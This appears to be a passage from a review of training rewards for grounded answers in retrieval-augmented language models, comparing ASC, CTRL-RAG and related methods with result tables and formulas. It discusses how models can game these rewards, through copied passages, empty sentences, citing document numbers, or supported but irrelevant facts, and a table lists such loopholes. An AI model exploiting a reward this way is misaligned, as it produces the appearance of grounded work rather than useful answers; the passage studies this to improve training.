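Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 and two Llama models on ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on those datasets and three others. The error rate is the percentage of authored sentences that Gemma-4-31B, a separate judge, labeled unsupported. The table gives average error rates over the five datasets, before and after training with ASC.

| Model | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied text | Refusals |
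|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

Errors fell for every model on every dataset, and the number of supported authored sentences rose. The exact error rates depend on a very strict cut-off, which the team chose to match human labels, but human annotators also found an improvement. They checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 250 questions and found 33.2% unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

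More support did not make the answers clearly more attractive overall. Two LLM judges compared whole answers and preferred ASC's to the untrained model's 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Both preferred the untrained model to every other trained model. Human annotators preferred ASC in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12, with the rest tied. Judges who could see the passages therefore found no loss of quality with ASC, which is encouraging for a method that rewards only support.

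ASC's advantage over the best alternative is less clear. That alternative also scores each sentence separately, but it gives credit for copied and empty ones. On the two smaller models, it had fewer errors than ASC, and the judges rated the two methods about equally. Pham and colleagues exclude a result from their comparison if copying, empty sentences or refusals rise by more than 3 percentage points, and this alternative typically raised copying by 3.8 points. With that limit, ASC had the lowest error rate in 18 of 20 cases, but with a limit of 10 points it did so in only 8. Each alternative also had only one training run.

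The tests for copied and empty sentences seem to matter. On Qwen3.5-9B, removing the test for copied sentences raised copying from 22% to 33%. Removing the test for empty sentences raised errors on ExpertQA from 3.7% to 7.5%.

ASC's largest drawback appears when the passages do not contain the answer. A refusal usually earns no credit, so the trained models almost stopped refusing. Gemma judged 85% of the untrained models' refusals to be justified, but the ASC models answered most of those questions anyway. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in these answers were unsupported, so the models mostly reported related facts from the passages instead of inventing an answer. The judge still preferred the refusal, and ASC won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, as Trust-Align does with its training pairs.

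### When copying is the aim

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that models whose answers copied more from their sources tended to hallucinate less, so they used DPO to make models copy more. Trained on data from only 365 questions, Llama 3 8B followed altered passages on 92.8% of FaithEval questions, compared with 80.2% for a model trained with Context-DPO.

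Both teams recognize that copied text is usually supported, but they disagree about what the reader needs. A doctor looking up a dosage or a lawyer checking a contract may prefer the exact words, which are also easy to find in the source. Someone who asks what a notice means for them needs the model to select the relevant parts and explain them.

Copying can make prose less natural. Long and colleagues compared several ways of prompting models to copy from a source. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. On Mistral 7B, answers assembled by reordering source sentences had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 27 for an ordinary prompt that asked for answers based on the source. Answers that the model revised for both copying and fluency averaged 21. Fluency therefore depends on how the model uses the copied text as well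 as how much it copies.

### CTRL-RAG: rewarding reliance on a document

CTRL-RAG does not ask a checker whether a sentence is supported. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead measure how much more likely the model finds its own answer when it has the right document. The training data label which of the supplied documents contain the evidence. The program computes the answer's log-probability with all the documents, removes the labelled documents one at a time, and uses the removal that lowers the probability most:

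$$E(y) = \log P(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log P(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the full set of documents and $D^+$ is the set that contains the evidence. "Old loans are due on 31 May" is much more likely with the library notice than without it, so $E$ is large. "Libraries lend books" is likely with or without the notice, so its $E$ is close to zero.

This total tends to grow with length, so a model could increase it by repeating facts from the document. The team therefore divide it by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, $T$, and give no reward when $E$ is 1 or less. Three invented answers show why they chose the square root:

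| Answer | $T$ | $E$ | $E/\sqrt{T}$ | $E/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States one fact from the notice | 16 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Repeats that fact at length | 64 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| States several facts | 64 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.63 |

Without an adjustment, the repetitive answer scores higher than the short one. Dividing by the full length $T$ ranks the short answer above the one with several facts. Only dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ ranks the most informative answer first and the repetitive one last. Similarly, in the training runs, answers became repetitive and ran to the maximum length when there was no adjustment. Dividing by $T$ slowed learning, while dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ let answers lengthen for a time and then level off.

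A model can rely on a document and still give a wrong answer, so Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying this reward by an accuracy score, which is 1 if the correct answer appears in the response and 0 otherwise. The next table gives accuracy on PRGB, a test that replaces facts with placeholders so models cannot answer from memory. The models either reasoned in writing before answering or answered directly.

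| Model and mode | SFT | Accuracy reward | CTRL-RAG reward | Both, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 84.7 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 74.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 84.5 | 85.9 | 89.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 73.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 79.3 |

The CTRL-RAG reward did better than the accuracy reward in three of the four cases and matched it in the fourth. This is good evidence that the models got better at finding the right answer in a document. Unlike the tests of ASC, these results do not show whether every sentence in a long answer has support.

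CTRL-RAG also avoids some of the shortcuts that a checker allows. Empty sentences and refusals should earn little, because the document barely raises the likelihood of an empty sentence and should make a refusal less likely when it contains the evidence. Copying probably earns a high reward, because an exact sentence from a document is far more likely when the model can see it. Tan and colleagues did not measure copying, but they found high scores on document numbers such as the "2" in "Doc 2", so a model could earn some reward by naming the document without using its contents well.

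The method also removes the usual divergence penalty. The team tried including it at four strengths, and each time training collapsed within 20 steps into falling rewards, garbled text or repetition. They argue that the penalty conflicts with a reward that depends on the model changing its own probabilities. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective directly keeps the prose close to the original model's, and none of the tests measured fluency.

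### What can earn each reward

Each of these rewards has at least one solution that is not useful, supported writing. Some of the examples below come from the experiments, while others follow from how the reward works:

| Reward | What could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Entailment of the exam answer | Stating the answer with no explanation |
| Entailment combined with a verifier's rating | A polished explanation with an invented reason that leads to the right answer |
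| Share of supported sentences | Copied passages, obvious statements or refusals |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | Reworded facts from the passages that do not answer the question |
| CTRL-RAG | Copied text, document numbers or a mistake taken from the document |
| CTRL-RAG multiplied by accuracy | The same, with the correct answer somewhere in the response |

One of ASC's published examples shows its weakness. When asked about California's tax rate on lottery winnings, the trained Qwen3.5-4B gave the tax rules and then explained that jackpot winners can choose 30 annual payments. The passage supports that sentence, and the model wrote it in its own words, but the payment option has nothing to do with tax.

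Controlling the amount of content closes some of these gaps. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to summarize hospital stays from patients' records. They paired summaries that made a similar number of claims and preferred the one with more supported and fewer contradicted claims. They also penalized repetition. As measured by GPT-4o, which was not used in training, the share of contradicted claims fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, and the number of supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6. In a separate comparison over three training runs, removing the controls on content and repetition raised the share of repeated text from 1.8% to 9.0% and lowered the number of supported claims from 13.1 to 12.4.

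Rewarding content can encourage padding, however. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained models to answer from memory, with web searches to check their claims. Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers shorter and less detailed. An early model, asked who Leon Wildes was, called him an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A reward for accuracy and detail would score that answer highly, so the team added a third term:

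$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, Q$$

Here $F$ is the number of correct claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $Q$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. With all three terms, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23% more correct facts with no loss of overall helpfulness. The third term discourages irrelevant facts, but it also brings back the judge's preferences, including any preference for longer answers.
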